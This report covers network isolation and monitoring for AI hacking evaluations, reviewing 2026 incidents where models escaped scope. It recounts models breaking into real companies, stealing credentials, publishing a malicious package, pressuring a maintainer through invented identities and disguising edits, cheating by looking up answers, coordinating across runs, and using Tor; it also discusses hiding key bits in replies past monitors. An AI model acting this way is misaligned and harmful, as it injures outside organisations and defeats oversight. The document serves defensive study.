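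*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if a data centre limits outbound data to 10 GB, a thief can't steal more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack. Text also compresses much better than model weights, so a lab could compress its legitimate replies and set a lower limit without refusing more customers.

A data limit protects large secrets but does little for small ones, such as keys. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a monitor that looks for data hidden in a model's replies. The monitor missed some attacks that hid a few hundredths of a bit per token, even after 250 replies. At 0.03 bits per token, a 1,000-token reply can hide 30 bits, so nine replies could carry a 256-bit key. The only good protection for keys is to keep them off machines that agents can reach.

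An egress budget also does little to protect outside companies, because an attack on a website may need only a few kilobytes. Protecting outsiders is the first priority when training on hacking tasks, so a budget can't make up for a loose allowlist.

### Hardening the proxy

Agents will attack the proxy itself, so the lab should plan for one of them taking it over. Envoy's documentation advises operators to assume that untrusted clients may be able to reach any address that the proxy can. It recommends a network firewall and default-deny rules around the proxy. These protections matter because the sample configuration in the same document forwards requests for any host, so an administrator who copied it unchanged would have no allowlist.

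The gateway firewall should let the proxy reach only allowlisted sites and should enforce the total data cap. An agent that took control of the proxy could then ignore its rules about HTTP methods and pages but would still face the limits on destinations and volume. Internal networks should refuse connections from the proxy. The proxy can send its logs to a collector that only accepts new entries, so an agent can't erase the record of how it got in.

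#### Fewer features

A proxy for agents needs very few features. Envoy's *HTTP dynamic forward proxy* describes how its forward proxy can be combined with many add-ons, including authentication, access rules and rate limits. Those three are useful, but each extra one adds code that handles an agent's input. Smokescreen does less and is easier to review, although its two blocklist flaws show that even a simple comparison of names can go wrong.

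The lab should also check the proxy's default settings. The proxy in Codex supports a second connection method, SOCKS5, unless the customer turns it off, and a lab whose tasks use only web pages doesn't need it. Smokescreen doesn't limit requests or open tunnels by default. The lab has to set a separate limit for each, because the limit on simultaneous requests doesn't cover tunnels that stay open after the request is complete. Without these limits, one busy group of agents could bring the proxy down, as agents brought down Artifactory on 4 July. When the proxy fails, web access should stop, with no backup route that skips the checks.

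A live proxy should also not cache responses, because agents in different runs could signal to each other through response times, as they can with a package cache.

#### No useful credentials

Anthropic recommends that customers keep credentials in a proxy outside the agent's sandbox. The agent sends requests without credentials, and the proxy adds them. This is good advice for a coding assistant that needs to use a company's accounts, because the agent never sees the credentials. In a cluster for training agents to hack, this design would put the most valuable secrets on the machine that agents have the most reason to attack. An agent could also use an account's permissions through the proxy without stealing the credentials.

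Public documentation usually needs no login, so the web proxy can usually run without credentials. If a task requires an account, the lab can create one for that task alone, with no rights elsewhere, and put its password in a small separate proxy that contacts only that site. The web proxy's cloud role should have no permissions, and the lab should block the proxy's access to the metadata service.

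#### A separate proxy for high-risk work

Hacking runs should have their own proxy, on different machines and with a different administrator login from the proxy for ordinary research runs. Research runs may need to search widely, which requires a long allowlist and perhaps live fetching. If both kinds of run shared a proxy, misidentifying a run could give a hacking agent those broader permissions. With two proxies, the sandbox's network rules control which proxy it can contact, and the proxy for hacking runs has no broad permissions to grant by mistake.

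If the lab has stored copies of every page the tasks need, the high-risk proxy doesn't need an outbound route. The lab can remove the proxy and let the sandboxes contact the page store directly.

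## Checking that the boundary holds

In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations from test environments that should have had no internet access. The models didn't have to bypass any control to get out, because the connection was open.

The environments came from Irregular, which tests the hacking skills of new AI models for several large labs. Each task was a capture-the-flag exercise against a fictional target. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environments did have access and neither company knew it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

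### What the models did

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 runs. None of the models had the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's released products.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. The fictional company in its task had the same name as a real website. In four runs the model had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop. In two of them it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

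Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, to get the fictional company to install it. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials that the model used to access the security company's live database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines' clocks showed the year 2026.

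The third case involved an unreleased research model. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working. The model scanned about 9,000 addresses looking for the target and broke into an unrelated company's application. It later identified the company as real and stopped.

Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of them by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed the attacks.

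#### The fourth incident

The July search missed some transcripts from environments that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting records for METR, which had agreed to investigate. One, from January, showed an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaking into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. That brought the total to seven runs.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. It first filtered these for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

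#### What the models made of the evidence

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had apparently mistaken the internet for a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

Mythos 5 could evidently recognise a real system when asked, but not while it was attacking one. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the output of each command from the incident, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies said yes for 79% of the outputs, whereas the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions during the incident.

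The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring. Anthropic restarted the run many times from the point where the model recognised the real company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of these replays.

Reminders about the rules also lost their effect quickly. When Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to attack only the systems named in its task, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the message came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. These runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a sentence at the start of the prompt would be a weak substitute for a firewall. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

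### One supplier and four labs

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that one of its models had also attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target. OpenAI (2026) reports that the model used a basic security flaw, then found and used credentials for the same site.

Meta disclosed its case on 5 August, saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access during testing and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report in The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the other company's internal systems. In September, Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reported that Google was the fourth lab.

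Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the scenario whose invented company name matched a real domain. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's production database. Irregular normally checks that an invented company name doesn't belong to anyone, but this check missed a little-known domain. The instructions gave the model its target's internal addresses, and in most runs the model stayed within them. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

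Irregular describes all the labs' disclosures as one issue from a single scenario. That fits OpenAI's case and the Opus 4.7 incident, but Anthropic reports that its three July incidents came from three different scenarios, and only one of them depended on the name. All three had the open connection in common. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests and that the company fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

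Irregular's critics have objected mainly to how little it disclosed. On 7 August, it declined to tell Martin (2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*) whether other clients had the same problem. According to Constantin, it had already told all four labs by then. Martin also contrasts Irregular's statement that the incidents involved no "sophisticated cyber action" with Anthropic's description of the "extensive lengths" Mythos 5 went to. Centers (2026, *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*) reports in the conservative outlet Blaze Media that critics dismissed Irregular's account as "marketing spin".

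Irregular says it waited so that its customers could disclose first. That is a normal courtesy, and other labs could already check for the same mistake because Anthropic had published the cause on 30 July. But the public did not learn for seven weeks that one supplier's error had affected four of the largest labs.

### Why sampling transcripts doesn't work

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran. For the others, it generally used automated tools to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards, which is a poor way to find events this rare.

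Suppose a lab has *N* runs, of which *k* are bad, and reads *n* of them at random. Each bad run has an *n*/*N* chance of being in the sample, so

P(at least one bad run in the sample) ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵏ.

With 6 bad runs in 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 runs would include at least one bad run about 4% of the time. Finding every incident is much harder, because two of the three July incidents occurred in only one run each.

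| Transcripts read | Chance of including a bad run | Chance of including all three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | Less than 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 93% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 50% |

Bad runs are harder to recognise than the table assumes, because nearly every transcript in a hacking test is full of attacks. According to Irregular, most existing tools flag legitimate attacks too. An attack on the wrong company may differ from an attack on the right one only in the address, which may appear hundreds of turns into the run. Reviewers can also miss an incident when they search every transcript. Anthropic's July review used an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed the January incident.

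A network log makes the same problem far easier. If a network should have no outside traffic, any connection to a public address is an error, whatever the agent was trying to do. A simple filter can find one such connection among millions of log lines. An ordinary program checking for updates would also reveal the open connection, so the lab may find it before an attack does.

This works only where the rule bans all outside traffic. According to OpenAI, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in a July test and noticed its own incident only when monitoring picked up unusual data transfers three days after the test began. The log also has to cover the package server and the proxy.

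### A connection test that has to fail

The open connection presumably existed in far more runs than the seven in which a model misused it. A lab can therefore find the fault much more easily by testing the network than by waiting for a model to do something wrong.

Before each run, a small program inside the sandbox should try to reach the internet. The control plane should not start the agent if the program succeeds, crashes or gives no answer. A two-second test (the duration is a guess) would add less than 0.1% to a 70-minute run.

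The test needs to try more than one web page. It should try to reach outside hosts by name and by numerical address, over both IPv4 and IPv6. It should also try to look up a public domain name, connect to the metadata service and the lab's own internal machines, and request something outside the allowlists from the package server and proxy.

A failed connection from the sandbox doesn't prove that the block works, because the outside machine may be down. To rule this out, the lab should use a destination it owns and have an ordinary internet-connected machine contact it at the same time. If that machine gets through and the sandbox doesn't, the failure is evidence that the block works. The lab should also check the destination's log, which should show no connections from the sandbox network.

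#### Where to run the test

Anthropic's incidents show why testing only the sandbox isn't enough. In the Opus 4.7 case, the agent's container had a direct internet connection, so a test there would have caught the error. But the research model reached the internet through its target machines, and Mythos 5 reached it with credentials it found during the task.

The test should therefore run from the target and every other machine the agent is supposed to take over, and it should try every credential in the task. People who build hacking tasks naturally think of the target as something to attack, so they can easily overlook that it has its own route to the internet.

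#### Names that belong to nobody

A network test won't reveal that a fictional company shares its name with a real one. Irregular now plans to recheck names before each run, because someone could register a matching domain after the task's designers have checked.

A simpler safeguard is to use one of the few domain endings, such as ".test", that internet standards reserve so nobody can register them. A task that uses one can't accidentally name a real website. If a reserved ending would make the task less realistic, the lab can buy the domain the task names. Neither measure would have helped with Anthropic's other two July incidents, in which the victims had no connection to the task's fictional names.

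#### Testing again after changes

A check that passes at the start of a run is weak evidence that the boundary still holds a day later, and runs can last up to 34 hours. Someone may loosen a firewall rule for another project, or the provider may change a default.

The lab can keep a few sandboxes that contain no agent but have the same image and network rules as the real ones, and repeat the connection test in each of them every ten minutes or so. If an error affects all sandboxes, these tests will reveal it within about ten minutes. These repeated tests should not run in the agents' own sandboxes, where an agent could interfere with them or investigators could mistake their traffic for the agent's.

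Each blocked probe should also produce an alert. If one doesn't, the firewall may be working but the alert system is broken, and without this test the lab would find out only during a real incident. The same tests should run automatically after every change to a firewall rule, disk image, cloud role or supporting service, before any agent starts under the new settings.

Scheduled tests cover only known routes. Anthropic also has its own models attack its sandboxes to find new routes. In its review of recent internal evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach outside resources it shouldn't have. Models had exploited various misconfigurations, but none of these led to damage outside the sandbox.

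### Alerts and decoys

The simplest rule is to raise an alert whenever a sandbox tries to make an outside connection, even if the firewall blocks it, because more attempts may follow.

The difficulty is the number of alerts. If 1% (an invented rate) of the 25,000 runs in one of Xiaomi's training steps made a stray connection attempt, staff would get 250 alerts per step and soon stop reading them. Most would probably come from programs checking for updates or agents trying to install a package in the usual way. The lab can prevent many of these alerts by switching off update checks in its images and pointing installers at the internal store.

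If a remaining alert is for a blocked attempt, it could end that run and leave a record for staff to review in batches. If the connection reached an outside machine, the alert should stop every run with the same network settings, because the fault probably affects all of them.

Decoy credentials are fake keys that open nothing and raise an alert when someone tries to use them, so they can catch an agent that has got somewhere it shouldn't be. They belong on the sandbox hosts, the package server and the proxy, where no task gives an agent a reason to look for keys and an alert is therefore nearly always worth investigating. They don't belong inside the practice target, where stealing credentials may be the point of the exercise. A lack of alerts is much weaker evidence that the boundary held, since an agent may overlook a decoy or recognise it as one.

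Anthropic has added a classifier, a program that checks each action during a run. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it looks for aggressive probing, escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Monitors of this kind miss some incidents, so they shouldn't replace the network controls.

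Training needs a different version of the classifier, because if a model loses reward whenever a monitor catches it, reinforcement learning may teach it to avoid getting caught. Anthropic modified the classifier for its training environments to reduce this incentive, but doesn't explain how. A network alarm creates less of this incentive if the lab doesn't use it to calculate reward.

### Stopping every run of one type

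OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts is to pause unless responders can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the alert at 12:03 on 19 July would have required a pause at 12:33, about five hours before responders began stopping the runs. During those five hours, the agents broke out of a container onto the host. This assumes that OpenAI would have classed the alert as severe and that the pause would have worked.

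But 30 minutes is a long time for an agent. In June, agents at OpenAI needed only 25 minutes to go from a newly found flaw to two administrator accounts. When something happens that should be impossible, such as a hacking sandbox completing a connection to a public website, it seems better to pause at once and investigate afterwards. A false alarm would waste some computing time. For ambiguous alerts, which may come many times a day, the 30-minute rule is a reasonable compromise.

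The lab also needs a way to carry out the pause. It should label every run with its task type, model version, disk image and network settings, so that one command can stop all runs with a given label. The command should first cut the runs' network access at the gateway, then freeze the sandboxes to preserve evidence for investigators. It should work with credentials stored outside the cluster, in case agents have taken over the cluster's management systems.

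Shutdown systems fail too. In July, OpenAI tried to shut down the model family behind the Hugging Face attack but missed one version, and in September its automatic shutdown system failed. A lab should rehearse a shutdown on real workloads, measure how long the last run takes to end, and check the result against the cloud provider's list of running machines, because the lab's own labels may be incomplete.

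Some effects of a run can continue after it is stopped. Stopping Mythos 5 after it had published its package would not have removed the package from PyPI. The plan should therefore list contacts at registries, hosting companies and other likely victims.

### Requirements for outside evaluators

Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its own security, and its compute clusters now block outbound traffic by default. It admits that this work left out evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". A lab's firewall rules don't apply to a supplier's network, so the lab has to rely on contracts and checks.

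In the Irregular cases, the model attacked outsiders from the evaluator's network. Earlier thinking about outside evaluators focused on a different danger. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published in May by RUSI, a British defence think tank, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It lists seven categories of risk, including model theft, tampering and stolen credentials. These categories mostly concern what somebody might do to the model or with access to it.

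Dividing controls into technical, procedural and contractual measures still helps, as does assigning each one to the lab, the evaluator or both. The Irregular incidents happened partly because each company could assume that the other had checked the connection.

#### Anthropic's terms of August 2026

On 31 August, Anthropic published practices it had asked every outside organisation to accept before testing its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. The company says it also follows them internally.

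| Requirement | What it addresses |
|---|---|
| A hardened sandbox with no internet by default; the only outside connection leads to the model's API, the interface through which programs use it | Machines that could reach the internet by mistake |
| A check of this setup before every evaluation | Each company assuming that the other had checked |
| A supervised attempt by the model to escape, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox | Flaws that a simple connection test can't find |
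| Proof that each task has a solution | Agents that search elsewhere when a target is offline |
| Clear limits in the prompt, phrased as instructions | Prompts that describe the network wrongly |
| Live monitoring that ends a run if it leaves its scope | Attacks that nobody notices for months |

It is better to tell a model "You should not access the internet" than "You do not have internet access." The instruction still applies if the firewall fails, whereas the claim becomes false and may lead the model to conclude that any website it finds must be fake.

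A task also has to remain solvable for the whole run. The research model's task was apparently solvable until the target shut down after 24 hours. In replays, Anthropic told that model it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model then gave up within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. Evaluators could add this option to every hacking task with almost no effort.

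Anthropic allows exceptions for tests that need internet access. It will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.

#### Checking the evaluator's work

An evaluator's promise to verify isolation is useful only if the lab can check that the evaluator kept it. Anthropic says it is doing more rigorous assurance work with its suppliers but gives little detail. The lab could supply its own connection test, have the evaluator run it in each sandbox and target, and receive the results directly. It could also require access to the network logs, where an open connection would show up even if both companies had misunderstood the setup.

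The lab already has one strong control because, in these evaluations, the model normally runs on the lab's servers and the evaluator's harness contacts it through the API. The lab could block API access until the connection test has passed. It could also stop all of an evaluator's runs by revoking the evaluator's key, without waiting for the evaluator to respond.

That key also needs protection. METR (2026), which evaluates models for several labs, disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit. The key gave access only to public models, but a key to an unreleased model without its safeguards would have been much more dangerous. This is presumably why Anthropic requires evaluators to keep keys outside the test environment. METR's initial search of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

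The time allowed for an evaluation is another term to negotiate. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. Anthropic now wants evaluators to test at length for escapes before they begin. That will be difficult on this schedule unless evaluators can approve an environment in advance and reuse it unchanged. If a contract demands both thorough checks and results in two days, evaluators will probably rush the checks to deliver the results.

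The contract should also cover how to handle incidents. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it and outside testers agree on isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and incident notices. Because one evaluator may serve several labs, its contracts should let it warn all of them about a shared fault immediately, without permission from the lab that found it.

### Regulators and the duty to report

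In August, Martin asked Irregular and the labs whether law enforcement had contacted them about possible computer misuse offences and whether any victims were considering legal action. None of them answered. It remained unclear who would be liable when a lab's model attacked a third party from a supplier's machines because the two companies had misunderstood each other.

The European Union's AI Act already requires companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A requirement worded that way might not cover the Irregular cases, because there was no working control to get around.

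The Next Web also points out that such duties begin only once a company knows about an incident. A company that never looks for incidents would therefore have nothing to report. Anthropic did not find an attack from January until August, and few other developers could search 481 million transcripts.

Regulators could require labs and their evaluators to test the boundary before each hacking run and to keep the network logs. An inspector could check both with far less effort than a lab needs to search its transcripts, and without judging what a model believed.

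## What a closed network costs in realism

Blocking the internet makes a hacking exercise safer but less like a real attack. Attackers read documentation, look up known flaws, download tools and research their targets online. A model tested without internet access may look less dangerous than it would be in an attacker's hands, and the lab may then release it with safeguards that are too weak.

Irregular defends controlled internet access as "at times critical for realistic evaluations," even though an open connection in its own tests let Claude models attack real companies. It says that scenarios lose fidelity without access. Its most advanced tests measure whether a model can run a whole campaign, from researching a company's systems to extracting data unnoticed, and much of a real campaign would take place online. Irregular has a commercial interest here because it sells these tests, but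 that doesn't affect whether its argument is sound.

The argument for internet access is strongest for evaluations that inform a release. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out, a success proves that a model has at least that much ability, so a test sets a lower bound. Without tools, a model's results can fall well below what it could do with them, and when a lab is choosing safeguards, underestimating a model's ability is more dangerous than overestimating it. The case for access is much weaker in training, because the lab decides which skills to teach and can pick tasks that don't need the internet.

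An open connection can't make a test fully realistic either. Real attackers also use stolen passwords, deceive strangers and break into other people's servers to hide their tracks, which no tester can permit. The agent can legitimately use the connection mostly for reading and downloading, and a lab can supply much of that in other ways.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, gave agents open internet access so they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes both choices as common practice in the field.

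The test compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
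| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares come from one difficult exercise, and the runs weren't independent, because some agents found and used what earlier agents had left online. The absence of incidents in the other models' 44 runs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a true incident rate of 5% would still produce that result about one time in ten.

#### What the agents did

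In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. According to the technical report that Willison describes, it had searched the internet for terms related to its task and found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. The agent invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. It also sent messages and files to real people. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

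The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being careful. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this incident its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to.

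One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind. According to OpenAI, the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol included reusing a GitHub token that another lab's agent had left exposed. AISI had used virtual machines to isolate the agents from its own infrastructure, but this couldn't keep the runs separate because agents in different runs could post to the same public sites.

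#### Detection and causes

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the activity had started on 25 July. If the agent had contacted GitHub only without Tor, its traffic would have looked like permitted traffic, and the alert might have come much later.

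AISI identifies several causes. It had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that decision. It had no live monitoring of the evaluation. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the agent's scope. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

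Willison was surprised that AISI had no network sandboxing, and thought the attacks were to be expected with the classifiers also turned off. The criticism is fair. AISI says it gave agents internet access so they could download tools, but a package server with no internet connection could have provided most of them.

AISI is now building detailed network controls into its cyber ranges, as it already had in its other evaluations. Staff must justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. AISI is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, and extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

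### Scores that access inflates

An agent with internet access can look up the answer. OpenAI reports that the vast majority of the cheating it sees involves finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. On 21 July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Tasks built from real vulnerabilities are especially easy to cheat on, because the fix is usually public and sometimes a working exploit is too.

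Whether looking up an exploit counts as cheating depends on what the lab wants to measure. An attacker who finds a working exploit online will use it, so a test of how much a model helps attackers with old flaws could reasonably allow the search. A test of whether the model can develop an exploit itself needs either unpublished flaws or reference material from before the flaws were disclosed.

Internet access can also let agents in different runs help each other. According to METR, most early messages on the July message board at OpenAI concerned valid solutions to the tasks, and some agents with identical tasks formed teams. When several agents develop a correct exploit together, the hacking is real, but the result overstates what one agent can do alone.

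These problems undermine the main argument for internet access. A success sets a lower bound on the agent's ability only if the agent solved the task itself. When the agent has internet access, the lab has to read the record of each success to find out whether it did.

### Scores that closure deflates

Closing the network can make a task impossible because the agent can't reach a file it needs or the package store lacks a required package. The agent then fails regardless of its skill, but the failure is scored as a lack of ability.

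A simple calculation shows how far the two errors can pull a score apart. Let *p* be the share of tasks a model can really solve, *b* the share that closure breaks, and *h* the share of its failures for which it could find an answer online. If the tasks break at random, then

closed score = *p*(1 − *b*)

open score = *p* + *h*(1 − *p*).

A model that can solve half the tasks would score 45% if closing the network broke a tenth of those tasks, and 60% if an open network let it find answers to a fifth of the tasks it would otherwise fail. (All three rates are invented.) The lab can find and fix broken tasks before the test by running each known solution in the closed sandbox. Preventing the model from looking up answers on an open network is much harder, because the lab must find every page that gives one away or catch every lookup afterwards. A closed network with well-tested tasks should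 therefore give the more accurate score.

#### Tasks that nobody has solved

Some tasks are impossible for reasons unrelated to the network. By July, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) remained unsolved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

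METR calls an ExploitGym task impossible if nobody could exploit the target through the specified vulnerability. ExploitGym isn't meant to include such tasks, but it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. An unsolved task may be impossible or just very difficult. If all 198 unsolved tasks were impossible, no model could score above 78% without cheating, and a model that solved 350 tasks would score 39% on the full set but 50% on the solvable tasks.

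METR found that the agents who started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. The link between unsolved tasks and the message board doesn't prove that impossibility caused the cheating, since hard tasks also give agents more time to explore. But a task broken by closing the network could well lead to cheating too, because the agent can't see why it keeps failing.

Deleting every unsolved task would be a mistake, because those tasks would reveal a jump in ability. A lab can keep them for evaluations under its strictest network controls and remove them from training, where an agent learns nothing from them unless it cheats.

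Agents also need an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. A model could learn from this to call every hard task broken. To prevent that, a lab could include tasks it knows are broken and reward stopping only on those. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a similar case, a misconfigured capture-the-flag task that can't be solved within its permitted scope.

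### Substitutes for the live internet

A lab can reproduce parts of the outside world inside its own network. The main options differ in what they imitate and in how much evidence there is on whether results carry over to real systems.

| Substitute | Fidelity | Main cost | Evidence that results carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber range | Good for moving between machines; often no live defenders | Designing new ranges as models master the old ones | Indirect, from real break-ins |
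| Simulated internet services | Good for publishing, messaging and opening accounts, if the imitation is detailed | Building each service and playing the people who use it | Weak, because models may recognise the imitation |
| Recorded web content | Good for reading; poor for forms and logins | Storage, and removing pages that contain answers | No known study for hacking tasks |
| Local copies of vulnerable software | High for the program itself; low for the organisation around it | Rebuilding old versions, and computing time | The most direct, from flaws found in real software |

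#### Local copies

Copies of real programs are the best-developed substitute. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects, each in its own container. The agent gets a description of a flaw and the code from before the fix, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. Testing a range of agents and models on it in 2025 took more than $40,000 in model fees and 1,000 GPU hours. *ExploitGym* goes further by requiring a working exploit, and its targets have adjustable defences, so a lab can measure how much each defence slows an agent down.

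*CyberGym* also describes agents searching real software for flaws without a specific one to reproduce, and reports practical security benefits. This is good evidence of transfer, because a flaw in an exact copy of a program is also present wherever the same version runs. It doesn't show that an agent could exploit the flaw against a company with different settings, other defences and staff who respond to alerts.

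#### Cyber ranges

A range tests more of an attack than a single exercise does, but it can quickly become too easy for new models. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10, according to AISI results quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Single exercises have become easier for models in a similar way. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them a year later. Once models solve a range reliably, the lab can no longer use it to tell them apart, and building a harder one takes skilled staff.

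In the 2026 incidents, models that labs had meant to test only in closed exercises broke into real companies, so at least some of their skills carry over from exercises to real systems. Anthropic says its models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and Irregular says the site in its main case lacked several common protections. The attack on Hugging Face, which used previously unknown flaws, suggests that more advanced skills carry over too. These incidents don't give a success rate, because nobody has counted the real systems that the models failed to break into.

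#### Simulated services

A simulated service lets a lab study actions that it could not allow on the live internet. The agent can publish a package to an imitation registry or send messages to fictional maintainers played by scripts or other models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models had, in simulations that put no real project at risk.

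The main weakness of a closed network is that behavior in it may not transfer to the real world. In Anthropic's imitation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Each time the newer models acted, they had first correctly stated that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these rates to the real world. The comparison between models is probably more useful than either figure alone.

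#### Invented names

Any scenario needs names for its companies, staff and projects, and those names can lead an agent to real companies, people or projects. In Irregular's main case the match was exact, but a looser match can be enough. One model in Irregular's tests went to a different site whose name was only somewhat similar, and AISI's agent found its mistaken target by searching for keywords.

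In a closed network, it does no harm if a name invented for a task happens to match a real organisation's. If the task has any live access, staff should search online as an agent might, before each set of runs, for the task's names, likely misspellings and distinctive phrases. They should change anything that leads to a real organisation.

### What models believe about the test

More convincing simulations also give a model more reason to think that a real system is simulated. Anthropic notes that hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target doesn't prove to a model that it has left the exercise. When automated scanners installed the package that Mythos 5 had published, the model took them for scripted actors. Anthropic's unreleased research model spent a long time testing its connection and at first concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet.

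Researchers have tried to measure such beliefs in several ways, none of them fully reliable. The simplest is to read what the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's chain of thought includes reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. This method can't detect a belief that the model doesn't write down. OpenAI warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings, and says readers should consider those results alongside its findings on test awareness.

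Anthropic also replayed the Mythos 5 run with edited evidence. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions didn't change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see the answer. Its stated belief was therefore a poor guide to its actions.

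Those statements can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A lab should give its monitors the facts about the network directly so they don't rely on the agent's account.

Hiding the test from the agent is difficult anyway. In April, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to conceal where the agent was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research.

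#### Telling the model the truth

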